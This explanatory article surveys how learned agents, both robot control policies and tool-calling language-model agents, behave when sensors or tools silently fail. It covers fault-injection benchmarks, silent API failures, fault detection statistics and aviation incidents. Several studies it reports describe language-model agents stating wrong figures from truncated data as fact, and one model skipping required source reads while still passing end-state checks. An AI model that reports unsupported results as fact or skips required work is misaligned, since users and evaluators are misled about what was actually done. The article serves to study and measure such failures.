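# How learned agents behave when their sensors or tools silently degrade

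## What does it mean for an agent's perception or tools to degrade silently?

A learned agent chooses its actions by a rule acquired from data, and it acts on information from outside, such as camera images, joint angles, search results or database rows. Its perception or tools degrade silently when that information is missing or wrong but still looks like ordinary input. In an experiment with deliberately broken tools, reported in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), an agent had to add up revenue across all the rows of a data set. The read returned only half the rows and raised no error. The agent correctly summed the rows it had and reported $32,000, when the true total was $48,750. A reader of the report would have had no reason to doubt the figure.

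Some learned agents are control policies, which are learned rules that map what the agent has observed to its next action. In a robot or a car, a policy runs in a loop, reading sensors many times a second and outputting a steering angle or a set of motor commands. Other agents are language models that call tools. The model writes a request, such as a database query, and the harness (the ordinary code around the model) runs it and pastes the result into the text the model reads next. A channel is any route by which information reaches either kind of agent, such as a sensor, a stored memory, or an API (the interface through which one program queries another). The text a language model reads can include an error message. A policy's input is usually a fixed array of numbers, and nothing in it marks a frozen or zeroed reading as faulty unless the designer has added a separate signal of sensor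 health.

Safety engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) takes its definitions from ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles. A fault is an abnormal condition that can make a component fail, an error is a difference between a value and the correct value, and a failure is the end of the intended behaviour. In the revenue case, the truncated read is the fault, the short list of rows in the model's context is the error, and the wrong report is the failure. An error need not cause a failure, because redundancy may compensate for it or the agent may never need the affected value.

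A fault is silent when the input stays well formed and no error appears, and loud when it comes with an error message, a timeout or a refusal. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis et al., 2004) makes the same distinction between signalled and unsignalled failures. However, it reserves the term "silent failure" for a system that delivers no output at all, which is nearly the opposite of what the term means in newer literature.

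### What reaches the agent, and for how long

Suppose a channel should deliver the value *o*(*t*) at time *t*. The value is missing if nothing or an empty value arrives, partial if only some of its parts arrive, and corrupted if a different value arrives. It is stale if the agent instead receives *o*(*t* − *k*), which was right *k* steps earlier but no longer matches the world.

| What arrives | Sensor example | Tool example |
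|---|---|---|
| Missing | A LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, drops out and leaves an empty scan | A people-search service returns no records because it does not recognise the job title in the query |
| Partial | A LiDAR loses part of its field of view | A database stops at its first 1,000 records |
| Corrupted | A radar signal bounces off several surfaces and produces a ghost target | A service ignores one of two filters and counts too many records |
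| Stale | Two sensors fall out of step, so the camera image lags behind the radar scan | A cache returns a price that has since changed |

The classes can overlap. If a tool returns only half the rows, the result is partial, but a total that an agent computes from them is corrupted, and a second agent that receives only the total cannot tell that rows are missing. Staleness can also lead to corruption. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) mentions stock counts that go negative because inventory updates arrive late. Unlike a negative count, most out-of-date counts do not look odd.

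How a fault affects the agent's data is independent of whether the agent is told about the fault. An agent gets no data when it lacks permission to open a file or when a search wrongly comes back empty, but only the first failure comes with an explanation. Faults also differ in origin, and Possenti and colleagues sort sensor faults into hardware, environmental, calibration and software faults, plus combinations of these. The origin matters to anyone who has to repair the sensor or prove it safe, but the policy receives only the resulting numbers.

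How an agent should respond to a fault depends partly on how long the fault lasts. ToolMaze, a benchmark of multi-step tool tasks by Zhu and colleagues, classifies faults as transient or permanent and as visible or silent, which gives four conditions. Its transient faults affect only the first call, so a plain retry succeeds. Its permanent faults require a different tool, or an orderly stop if no other tool can do the job. Kaynar and colleagues give timeouts, network errors and locked databases a 50% chance of clearing on a retry, whereas their truncated reads come back truncated every time. Faults that are both persistent and silent are difficult to handle because a retry returns another wrong value, and if the two values match, the agent may mistake the match for confirmation.

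### Detecting, replanning, recovering, reporting

An agent that meets a fault has to detect it, change its plan, still reach the goal, and report truthfully what happened. A single success score combines all four. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, points out that a trial may fail because the agent never noticed the fault or because it noticed the fault but couldn't work around it, and that these two failures need different remedies.

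Kraishan therefore scores the stages separately. For detection, a judge model classifies whether the agent treated a tool result as a problem, based on the call, the result and the agent's next words, without being told whether there was a fault. On 92 trials that a human also coded, the two labels matched 85.9% of the time, which is decent for a judgement about language but leaves some noise in every detection rate. Replanning means that the agent's next action differs in tool or arguments from the one that hit the fault. An agent that accepts a wrong value and moves on to the next step also meets this definition, so the measure is more informative for loud faults than for silent ones. Recovery means that the environment ends in the same state as in a fault-free run by the same model on the same task. Pairs of fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time,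 so a recovery rate of 60% would be close to normal variation.

Evaluations should score honest reporting separately. Kaynar and colleagues grade each final answer as correct, as a fabrication, or as an honest failure, in which the agent reports that the data were unavailable or gives no result. A fabrication is any wrong or unsupported value that the agent states as fact, whether or not it intended to deceive. The agent that reported $32,000 calculated that figure honestly from the rows it had, but its answer still counts as a fabrication.

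An agent can also reach the correct outcome while skipping required work. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) had agents file issues and reports in GitLab, a platform for managing software projects, and scored the end state, the required steps and the final response. Of 1,879 runs with known outcomes, 318 reached the correct state but failed the full requirements, and in 311 of those the agent skipped required reads of the source material. The prompt supplied the exact text to file, so an agent could produce the right document without reading the source. GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, did this even when every tool worked. In one condition, all 32 of its fault-free runs ended in the correct state, but only 17 met the full requirements. An agent that skips these reads would pass an end-state test but could not notice a fault in the files it never opened.

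### Breaking channels on purpose

Real faults seldom occur when researchers can study them, so researchers create them. In fault injection, the experimenter places code between the agent and a sensor or tool, changes what passes through at a controlled point, and keeps the true value for scoring. Kraishan's version injects one fault, on the first eligible call after a set step. To make the fault silent, it lets the call succeed and alters only the returned value, for instance by changing a number by 20 to 60 percent or dropping an item from a list. The environment remains in the state that a successful call would produce, so the agent can still recover.

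A fault in a tool can't test an agent that never calls that tool. Kraishan had to exclude 226 of 1,920 trials because the planned fault never occurred. Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by attaching the fault to a group of interchangeable tools, so that whichever one the agent picks first breaks.

Possenti and colleagues have released a toolkit of 94 sensor-fault routines (41 for cameras, 27 for LiDAR and 26 for radar). Each routine has four levels of severity, and the faults come in bursts of consecutive frames. The toolkit labels every frame, so a tester knows exactly when a fault detector should have fired. Their demonstrations alter recordings from the Boreas driving data set. Recordings are suitable for testing perception and fault detectors, but finding out where a policy would have steered after the image degraded requires a simulator or a vehicle.

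Injecting faults shows how an agent responds to them but not how often they occur, because the experimenter chose them. There is little field evidence on sensor faults. Possenti and colleagues note that public data sets on difficult driving concentrate on weather and contain few hardware, calibration or software faults. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) stresses a related weakness in simulated tools. A simulator builds its responses from a service's documentation, and no documentation mentions that the service will silently discard part of a request. Someone has to query the real service to find that out.

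### Silent faults in real services

In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) define a silent API failure as a reply that carries a success status but does not answer the request. They tested 15 public research APIs for such failures as groundwork for SilentGuard, a set of checks that run in the harness. They sent each API a query with no filter, the same query with the documented filter, and two or three versions with a plausible but wrong filter name. If a query with a misnamed filter returns exactly the same count as the unfiltered query, the API has ignored the filter.

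Ten of the 15 did this for at least one wrong name, with HTTP status 200 (the web's code for success) and no warning. ChEMBL, a database of bioactive molecules, returned a count of 2,921,148 instead of 4,225, which is 691 times too high. UniProtKB, a protein database, returned a count 83 times too high. But five of the ten overcounted by a factor of little more than four at most. The wildlife database iNaturalist, for example, returned 18,185 instead of 11,212. These smaller errors are arguably more dangerous, because a careful reader might question a count of nearly three million but would be unlikely to question 18,185.

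Dip and colleagues also tested two other mistakes. When a request asked for more records per page than the service allows, 6 of the 14 services they could test returned a shorter page and no error. Three services dropped a filter when its value contained a typo, such as a malformed date. In all, 11 of the 15 services showed at least one silent fault. OpenAlex, Crossref and openFDA rejected all three kinds of mistake with an error, so failing silently is a design choice. The 11 of 15 figure is the share of services that can fail silently after a plausible mistake, not an estimate of how often ordinary calls go wrong.

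These probes called the services directly, but an agent often reaches an API through a wrapper, code that presents the API to the model as a tool. Information can be lost in the wrapper too. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) audited ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for AI agents. It defines a silent failure as one where the call appears to succeed, the returned information is insufficient for the task (for example, because it is incomplete, altered or ambiguous), and neither the agent nor the user is adequately notified. A language-model agent proposed suspected failures by comparing documentation, release notes and bug reports. After automated tests, two authors checked 198 test cases on 15 tools by hand and confirmed 91 failures.

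They placed 52 of the 91 in the API layer and 25 in the wrapper. The wrapper for BV-BRC, a microbial genome resource, drops the quality scores that the API supplies, so an agent cannot tell a good genome from a poor one. The search tool for EMDB, an archive of electron-microscopy data, stops at 1,000 of more than 61,000 records.

The ratio of 91 to 198 is not a prevalence rate, because the audit examined only suspected cases. The definition also covers website features that an API lacks, such as the pathway-mapping tools of the KEGG biology database, which many engineers would just call missing features. The split between layers depends partly on the method, because comparing documents reveals gaps in APIs and wrappers more readily than misreadings by an agent. The audit is better read as a catalogue of ways information gets lost before it reaches the model.

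Li and colleagues found that how a service publishes its rules predicts silent failure. A service can list a parameter's accepted values in a machine-readable schema, which software can enforce, or describe them in prose that only a reader can act on. On one people-search service, a query for the seniority level "vp" at companies of a certain size returned 28,417 records. Changing "vp" to "vice_president" returned zero. Keeping "vp" but typing the company size with a hyphen instead of the expected comma returned 160,884, the same number as with no size filter.

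Their probe turns such comparisons into a procedure. For each parameter it makes a base call without the parameter, a call with a valid value, and a call with an altered value of the sort a language model might plausibly write. It then compares the result counts and the first five rows:

- If the altered call comes back empty and the valid one does not, the failure is a *silent empty*.
- If the altered call matches the base call, the service has discarded the filter, a *silent drop*.
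- If it matches the valid call, the service understood the variant and there is no failure.
- Anything else is a *silent coercion*, in which the service has read the value as something different.

The team scored 219 altered calls, covering 71 parameters from 27 vendors. Excluding calls that the services still understood, all 111 calls that broke a machine-readable rule returned an explicit error, while 44 of the 61 that broke a rule stated only in prose failed silently. But 110 of the 111 errors came from a validator that stopped the requests before they reached a vendor. The validator belongs to Monid, the intermediary the team used to call the vendors, and the authors are affiliated with Monid. The result therefore shows what a validator can catch when the schema gives it a rule to check, but it provides little evidence of how vendors behave without a validator.

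Li and colleagues also measured how common this exposure is, using 721,320 parameters in 2,501 published API descriptions. Only 15.2% of the parameters have any machine-checkable rule, though many of the others may not need one. In 40.1% of the descriptions, there is at least one explicit gap, where the prose states a rule that the schema omits. These gaps affect few individual parameters: 0.3% for lists of accepted values, 1.6% for formats and 0.5% for numerical limits.

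The probe missed one kind of silent failure entirely. The documentation for a vehicle-listing service describes the condition filter as "used or new", but the filter also accepts a code for certified pre-owned cars. When the task asked for certified pre-owned cars, language models sent "used" in 23 of 23 attempts and got back 21 plausible rows of the wrong cars. The service had answered the request it received, so only someone who knew what the user wanted could tell that anything had gone wrong.

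## When can an agent tell that an input channel has failed?

An agent has to infer from a channel's readings whether the channel still works. The usual mathematical model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The world moves between states that the agent cannot see, and each state makes some observations more likely than others. The agent chooses actions using its belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. To represent silent faults, a designer adds the channel's health to the hidden state. Once the channel fails, its readings depend on the fault as well as the world. For example, a frozen sensor repeats its last value, and a tool that drops a filter returns the count for a broader query.

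In *Semantics-Aware Active Fault Detection in Status Updating Systems*, Stamatakis, Pappas and colleagues (2022) build a model of this sort for a remote sensor that sends updates to a monitor by radio. The sensor, the link that carries its updates and the link that carries the monitor's requests can each be healthy or faulty, which gives eight hidden health states. The monitor observes only whether an update arrived. Because a healthy sensor sends updates only some of the time, a time slot without one may mean that there is a fault or that a healthy sensor didn't send anything.

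Each observation changes the agent's belief through Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

odds of a fault after the reading = odds before × (probability of the reading if faulty ÷ probability if healthy)

The factor in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A reading counts as evidence of a fault only if this ratio is above 1.

### A frozen sensor

Suppose a sensor has a 1% chance of being frozen. A healthy sensor repeats its previous reading 10% of the time, and a frozen one always does. The odds of a fault start at 1 to 99, and every repeat multiplies them by 10. After two repeats the probability of a fault is about 50%, and after three it is about 91%. A single changed reading brings the probability to zero, because a frozen sensor's reading cannot change.

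Whether an agent concludes that a sensor has failed depends heavily on how often it expects a working sensor to repeat a reading. A thermometer in a room with a steady temperature may show the same value for hours, and an agent that assumed a 10% repeat rate would soon be nearly certain of a fault that didn't exist.

Suppose instead that the faulty channel replays old data, so its values follow the same distribution as healthy readings, and that the agent has nothing to compare them with. Each reading is then equally likely whether the channel is faulty or healthy. The likelihood ratio is always 1, so the probability of a fault stays at 1% however many readings the agent receives.

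When the readings can't show whether a channel has failed, the agent's belief can change only with time, and only if the channel may fail at any step. With a 0.1% chance of failure per step, a sensor that worked at the start is more likely broken than not after 693 steps, whatever it reads. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) describes an alarm that relies on this prior knowledge alone, which amounts to replacing a part on schedule.

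### When to stop

Let *p* be the probability of a fault, *c* the cost of a needless stop and *L* the cost of acting on bad data. Assume that acting on good data and stopping on bad data cost nothing. Stopping then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*, and carrying on has an expected cost of *pL*. Stopping is cheaper when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*c*, which rearranges to

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *L*)

Foo and Chang (2026), in *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction*, derive the same threshold for a doctor who must weigh treating a healthy patient against missing a sick one. For the frozen sensor, it gives the following:

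| Repeats in a row | Probability of a fault | Stop if *L* is more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 99 × *c* |
| 1 | 9.2% | 9.9 × *c* |
| 2 | 50.3% | 0.99 × *c* |
| 3 | 91.0% | 0.099 × *c* |

If acting on bad data is more than 99 times as harmful as stopping needlessly, the agent shouldn't rely on this sensor until it has seen the reading change.

*Removable Defects* (2026), a paper on the economics of deliberately limited systems, concludes from this that the threshold must be adjustable, because the same detector should become more cautious as the stakes rise. It also cites an earlier result that, when the acting system is limited in what it can represent, the best rule for declining to act is a separate function rather than a cut-off on that system's own confidence. This matters for silent faults because a policy trained only on healthy data may be fully confident in a plausible but wrong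 reading.

As a third option, the agent can often wait for more evidence. Foo and Chang's rule is to wait only if the next observation should reduce the expected loss by more than the delay adds. For the frozen sensor before any repeats, with *c* = 1 and *L* = 50, acting at once has an expected loss of 0.5. If the agent waits for one reading and stops only if it repeats, it loses something only when a healthy sensor happens to repeat, and the expected loss falls to 0.099. The reading is therefore worth waiting for if the delay adds less than about 0.4. Waiting for a reading from the replaying channel has no value, because the reading could not change the decision.

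### False alarms and delay

Most channels work for a while and then fail, and the agent needs to notice soon afterwards. Statisticians call this problem sequential change detection. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, survey the main methods, including CUSUM (short for cumulative sum). Suppose the readings follow a distribution *f*₀ before the fault and *f*₁ after it. CUSUM keeps a running score *W*, which starts at zero and changes with each reading *x*:

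new *W* = max(0, old *W* + log[*f*₁(*x*) / *f*₀(*x*)])

The alarm goes off when the score *W* reaches a threshold *b*. The logarithm is negative on average for healthy data, so the score keeps falling back to zero, but it is positive on average for faulty data, so the score climbs. For the frozen sensor, each repeated reading adds log 10 (about 2.3) and any changed reading resets the score, so CUSUM just counts consecutive repeats.

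A lower threshold detects faults sooner but raises more false alarms. Xie and colleagues show this on noisy data with a standard deviation of 1, whose mean shifts from 0 to 0.1 at sample 500, a change too small to see in a plot. With a threshold of *b* = 2, the alarm comes 60 samples after the shift. A threshold of *b* = 1 would detect the shift sooner, but it raises a false alarm at sample 112. Single runs like this vary a lot. In Veeravalli and Banerjee's plot of the same shift, a different detector takes about 500 samples to detect it.

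When false alarms are rare, the best detectors take an average of roughly |log *α*| / *D* readings to detect a fault, where *α* is the false-alarm rate. *D*, the average of log[*f*₁(*x*) / *f*₀(*x*)] over faulty readings, measures how much the distribution of faulty readings, *f*₁, differs from that of healthy readings, *f*₀. Because this delay depends on *α* only through its logarithm, a large reduction in false alarms adds comparatively little delay. In simulations by Veeravalli and Banerjee with a mean shift of 1, cutting the probability of a false alarm from 12% to 0.00056% lengthened the average delay only from 7 readings to 28.

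Subtle faults take much longer to detect. When a fault shifts the mean of normally distributed data, halving the shift quadruples the detection delay. If faulty and healthy readings have the same distribution, *D* is zero and no choice of threshold makes the fault detectable.

*Removable Defects* similarly finds that as the stakes *L* rise, the resources needed to run the detector grow only with log *L*, even though the tolerable rate of missed faults shrinks in proportion to 1/*L*. Certifying such a low miss rate from data is harder, because the number of labelled failures required grows in proportion to *L*.

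These results assume that the designer knows *f*₁, the distribution of readings after the fault. That assumption is reasonable for a frozen sensor but not for a fault nobody has seen before. A detector can still look for departures from healthy behaviour, but it will also react to unusual events in the world.

### Where the evidence comes from

An agent can tell from a reading that a channel has failed only if it can compare the reading with something else, such as another channel, a prediction, a physical or logical constraint, or the response to a deliberate test.

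Engineers often express the comparison as a residual, the measured value minus the value that a model of the system predicts. *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals* (2019) notes that a healthy system's residual would ideally be zero, but noise and modelling errors make it deviate, so a statistical test is needed to determine when a deviation is significant. The prediction can also come from a learned world model. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025) describe agents that ignore the sensors that disagree most with such a model.

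An agent can compute a residual only if it has more equations than unknowns. A water tank with a level gauge and flow meters on its inlet and outlet has three unknowns (level, inflow and outflow) and three instruments, each of which supplies one equation. Conservation of water adds a fourth, because the level must rise at a rate set by inflow minus outflow. The agent can use this surplus equation to check the readings. If they violate it, at least one instrument is wrong, though the equation alone doesn't identify which.

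Without the outlet meter, three equations exactly determine three unknowns. If the level gauge then sticks, some value of the outflow will always be consistent with its readings. *Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis Capabilities for Wind Turbine Hydraulic Pitch Systems* (2023) states the general rule that a fault is undetectable in a part of a system that has just enough equations to determine its unknowns.

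Active tests can reveal faults that passive monitoring misses. Stamatakis and colleagues point out that passive monitoring can fail when healthy and faulty behaviour overlap, or when a controller compensates for the fault and hides it. Their monitor can send a probe that makes a healthy sensor transmit in the next time slot. If a healthy sensor normally transmits in half of all slots, an empty slot without a probe only doubles the odds of a fault, but an empty slot after a probe means the sensor or one of the links has failed.

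Probes use energy and bandwidth, so the monitor incurs a fixed penalty for each one, plus a penalty that grows with its uncertainty about the sensor's health and with the age of the last update. The paper shows that for some values of the fixed penalty, the best policy is again a threshold rule. The altered calls that Li and colleagues sent to web services were also active tests.

### Faults that look normal from every angle

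A check that uses only a tool's response cannot distinguish a faulty service from a correct one when both could return the same response. It must either accept that response in both cases or reject it in both. The count of 18,185 records that iNaturalist returned was correct for the query without its filter, so no one could tell from the number alone that the filter was missing.

Dip and colleagues tested this kind of check on silently wrong counts, using rules learned from clean responses. The rules fired on 3.5% of runs with a fault and 6.2% of runs without one, so an alarm was, if anything, weak evidence that the count was right. Detecting these faults takes extra queries, for instance to check whether the number of records that meet a condition plus the number that don't equals the total. This check fails if the fault distorts all the counts but they still add up.

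Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012) prove in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* that, in linear models of systems such as power grids, corruption is undetectable if the measurements it produces could also have come from normal operation. A monitor that uses a model of how the system changes over time detects more corruption than one that checks each moment separately. Adding test signals doesn't improve detection further in their setting, but they assume an attacker who knows the whole system. An accidental fault does not adapt to a test signal, so the signal can still expose it.

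### Why better data helps where better optimisation does not

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study the problem for the reward, the number that a reinforcement-learning agent receives as a score for its behaviour and learns to maximise. In their model, each state of the world has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function may change the value that the agent observes.

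If any corruption is possible, the agent cannot learn the true rewards. For every world in which a state is worth *r*, there is another in which it is worth 1 − *r* and a different corruption produces the same observed value. The agent sees the same data in both worlds, so it behaves the same way, and the more true reward it collects in one, the less it collects in the other. Everitt and colleagues measure regret, the shortfall in true reward compared with an agent that knows the truth. They prove that no policy's worst-case regret can be less than half that of the worst policy.

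Limiting the corruption doesn't solve the problem by itself. An agent can do almost as badly as possible even in some environments where only a few states are corrupt, high rewards are common and it can move freely. This is true even if the agent treats observed reward only as evidence of the true reward, and maximises its estimate of the true reward. With 100 potentially corrupt states, it may lose 0.99 of a possible reward of 1 at every step.

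Independent observations of the same reward can remove ambiguity about its true value. Suppose there are two states, and at most one corrupts what the agent observes there. An ordinary agent learns a state's reward only by visiting that state. If it observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, the true rewards could be (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1). Now suppose the agent receives information about both states wherever it is, perhaps from a human evaluator. If it observes (0, 1) in both states, then (0, 1) must be true, because at least one of the states is not corrupt.

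An agent can find a state's true reward by majority vote if at most *q* states are corrupt and it can observe that reward from more than 2*q* states. Observing the reward from one state known to be uncorrupted is also enough. Everitt and colleagues limit the damage without extra data by having the agent choose at random among states with high observed rewards instead of always taking the highest. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and high rewards are common, the average regret is at most about 0.06. But this agent still doesn't know which states are corrupt. The mirror-world argument requires only that two worlds produce the same observations, so the same ambiguity can arise with a camera or a database.

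A majority vote is reliable only if the number of faults stays within the assumed limit. Airbus A320-family jets have three angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Three are enough if at most one fails. In November 2014, two of these sensors stuck on an A321 (Aviation Safety Network, *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*). The flight computer used the two similar values, discarded the correct third one and lowered the nose to prevent a stall, although the aircraft was not about to stall. The aircraft would have needed five sensors to guarantee a correct majority with two faulty ones.

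Faults with a shared cause make such failures more likely. The Flight Safety Foundation recounts the official investigation of an A320 that crashed off Perpignan, France, in November 2008. Three days before the crash, workers rinsed the aircraft and water entered two of its three sensors. The water froze soon after the aircraft reached cruising altitude, fixing the sensors at 4.2 and 3.7 degrees. Both values were normal for cruising flight, and the crew did not notice.

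Later in the flight, the crew slowed the aircraft to check that its stall protections would activate, which was in effect an active test. The protections never activated, because the frozen sensors could not register the rising angle. The third sensor eventually triggered a stall warning. But the crew had begun the test at about 4,000 feet, although the manual required at least 10,000. They lost control, and all seven people on board died.

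## What do reinforcement-learning policies do when sensors drop out, freeze or send wrong values?

A standard policy network has no special response to a broken sensor. It passes a fixed-length list of numbers through several layers of learned calculations and outputs an action, whether or not the numbers are correct. Suppose one input gives a car's distance from the centre line, and a fault sets it to zero. The network then steers as it would for a car in the middle of the road. If the reading freezes instead, the network keeps correcting for a position that the car has already left. Designers often rescale inputs so that zero stands for the average reading, which makes an input that a fault has set to zero look normal.

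Ordinary training does nothing to make a policy handle sensor failures if none occur during training. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy's weights to increase reward in the situations that come up during training, so a policy that could handle a failed sensor gets no more reward than one that would crash.

A network can come to depend on a sensor it doesn't need. In *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023) trained policies on five simulated locomotion tasks, then set a single input to zero or to a comparatively large constant. Scores dropped for all the learning algorithms they tried, including soft actor-critic (SAC), which did best when the sensors worked. The sensor wasn't essential, since controllers that move each joint in a fixed rhythm, without reading any sensors, did about as well as proximal policy optimisation,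 another standard algorithm, when no sensor was broken. A version of SAC trained with noise on that input learned to ignore it.

### Two blocked sensors in a racing game

In an early test, *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) compared two kinds of driver in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. One was a neural network that read 29 sensors and set the steering and acceleration. The other was a pair of short, readable programs that a search procedure wrote to imitate the network. Each program used a few if-statements to choose between simple feedback rules, which responded to the current error, its recent total and how fast it was changing.

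The team then gave each reading from two sensors, engine speed and the car's position across the track, a fixed chance of coming back null. The table shows how far each driver got before crashing.

| Track | Driver | Lap time, no faults | Blocked 50% of the time | Blocked 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 | Network | 54 s | 21 m | 17 m |
| CG-Speedway-1 | Programs | 62 s | 1,976 m | 200 m |
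| Aalborg | Network | 1 min 50 s | 71 m | 20 m |
| Aalborg | Programs | 2 min 39 s | 1,477 m | 287 m |

Verma and colleagues chose these two sensors because the programs depend on them. The network crashed within a few car lengths on the easier track, even though this choice should have favoured it by leaving it 27 working sensors.

One of the acceleration programs illustrates a possible reason. It sets a target engine speed of 0.44 (on a scale from 0 to 1) when the car is almost exactly on the centre line, and 0.40 everywhere else. If a null reading arrives as a zero, the program wrongly treats the car as centred, but this raises the target from 0.40 to 0.44 at most. A network with several layers of hundreds of units has no such built-in limit. This can only be part of the explanation, because the steering program also reads the track position, and a false zero matters more there.

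The comparison is also limited because it covers one pair of sensors and gives one distance per condition, without showing how much repeated races would vary. The programs also drove more slowly and steered more smoothly, so they had more room for error. The network was fragile in general. On four tracks it had not trained on, it crashed every time with all its sensors working, while the programs finished. It still covered at least 1,608 m on each of those tracks, so the blocked sensors did far more damage than unfamiliar roads. The test is good evidence that a fast neural driver of that period could fail badly when two inputs became unreliable, but weaker evidence that programs are safer than networks. It did not cover frozen readings or plausible wrong ones.

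### Agents that train with the faults switched on

Both of these experiments broke the sensors after training. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, left the faults on throughout training, so their agents could adapt. They trained two leading algorithms of the time, D4PG and DMPO, for 30,000 episodes on each of four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and walking with a two-legged, a four-legged and a humanoid body. A stuck sensor repeated its last value for a set number of steps, and a dropped sensor sent a default value. The team varied the probability and duration of the faults. Each type of fault significantly reduced final performance.

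Another experiment added inputs that contained only random noise. On three of the four tasks the agents still reached their best scores, though sometimes more slowly, so they could learn to discount an input that was always worthless. An input that is usually informative but occasionally wrong is harder to handle, because an agent can't ignore it without losing information or use it without sometimes acting on a false value.

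Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also combined the sensor faults with other disturbances, including noise, delays and changes to the robot's body. At the easy level, a sensor had a 1% chance of sticking or dropping out for one step. Each easy disturbance alone left the agents close to their best performance, but all of them together cut D4PG's score from 983 to 514 on the two-legged walker and from 934 to 103 on the humanoid. At the medium level, with a 5% chance of a five-step fault, D4PG scored 75 on the walker and about 1 on the humanoid. It is unclear from these figures how much of the loss came from the sensors. The results suggest that a policy that tolerates each disturbance alone may fail when several mild ones coincide, as they might on an ageing machine.

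### Where results stand now

Benchmarks have since become broader. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) disrupts observations, actions, rewards and physics in more than 60 tasks, and finds deficiencies in current algorithms. But *MEMBOT* (2025), a paper on robots with intermittent sensing, says thorough benchmarks of blocked sensors are still relatively rare.

Some benchmarks also test anomaly detectors rather than the policy's response. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) injects nine kinds of anomaly into the flights of a trained lunar-lander agent and scores eight external detectors. Several identify altered observations accurately, but delayed observations remain difficult to detect. The benchmark adds observation faults to a recording after the flight ends, so the scores don't show how the agent would have responded to them.

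In *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail*, Ziegler, Özen and colleagues (2026) ran an existing walking policy, designed to control many different robots, unchanged on a simulated four-legged Go2. They commanded a speed of 0.5 m/s for 20 seconds and gave one sensor a fault from the first step: an offset, a stuck reading, drift, dropouts or spikes. They tested 20 faults from 16 random starts each, both with and without a hard push, for a total of 640 episodes.

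The robot completed 373 of the test episodes, but it moved at roughly the commanded velocity in only 259 of those. In the other 114 it stayed upright but went at the wrong speed or in the wrong direction, so an alarm triggered only by falls would have missed them. The effect depended heavily on which sensor failed. A constant error of 0.3 radians per second (about 17 degrees per second) in the gyroscope's turning rate prevented proper walking in all 16 test episodes. An offset in one thigh joint's angle sensor made the robot drift sideways, and it walked properly in only 3 of 16 episodes. Faults in the contact sensor of the front-left foot did no measurable harm, as the robot walked in 76 of 96 episodes with the fault and 75 of 96 without it.

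The overall success rate of 40% should be interpreted cautiously. Even with healthy sensors, the robot walked properly in only 35 of 64 episodes when the set included pushes and sensor noise, although it did so in all 16 that had neither. Ziegler and colleagues also chose some of the faults based on how their own method for identifying the broken sensor had performed in early trials. The untreated policy walked in 32% of episodes with those faults and 47% of episodes with the rest.

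Robot arms that learn by imitation show a similar dependence on sensors. Their policies copy recorded demonstrations instead of maximising a reward, but they also map sensor inputs to actions. In *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?*, Rasool, Pack and Ahmed (2026) trained simulated arms to handle cubes using colour images, with or without depth maps, which give the distance at each pixel. They then removed the depth information from the trained policies, either by setting every pixel to the same middling distance or by substituting a depth map from a different scene. The success rates in the table are calculated from the differences they reported, and the rows differ in the task and in the network that processes the colour images.

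| Task and image network | Colour only | With perfect depth | Depth blanked | Depth from another scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickCube, ResNet-18 | 48% | 56% | 13% | 47% |
| PickCube, DINOv2 | 76% | 85% | 51% | 59% |
| PickCube, MoGe-2 | 69% | 78% | 25% | 47% |
| StackCube, ResNet-18 | 44% | 61% | 13% | 47% |

Perfect depth raised performance by 8 to 17 percentage points, although the smaller gains on PickCube were not statistically significant on their own. Blanking the depth lowered it by 34 to 53 points. All four policies then did much worse than the ones that had never had a depth camera, even though the colour images were intact. Adding a sensor can therefore make a robot perform worse than it would without one, if the policy comes to rely on the sensor and the sensor then fails.

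The size of a sensor error was a poor predictor of how much it reduced success. When Rasool and colleagues gave policies trained on perfect depth 20 times the noise of a real wrist camera, success changed by about one point at most. But holes, which are patches where the camera returns no distance, reduced success when they first appeared after training, sometimes to below the level of colour-only policies. The policies received a mask that marked the holes as invalid, but they had trained on complete depth and so had no reason to learn what the mask meant.

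Some policies cope with missing or wrong sensor data. *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* (2026) tested a walking robot after deleting points from its depth data or replacing them with random ones, at levels beyond those in its training. Success rates did not fall and sometimes rose slightly. The paper's explanation is that fewer valid points leave more of the robot's map uncertain, and the policy has learned to move more conservatively over uncertain ground. With the front upper camera disabled, the robot still crossed most terrain but struggled to climb high obstacles.

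### Do networks fall back on a default?

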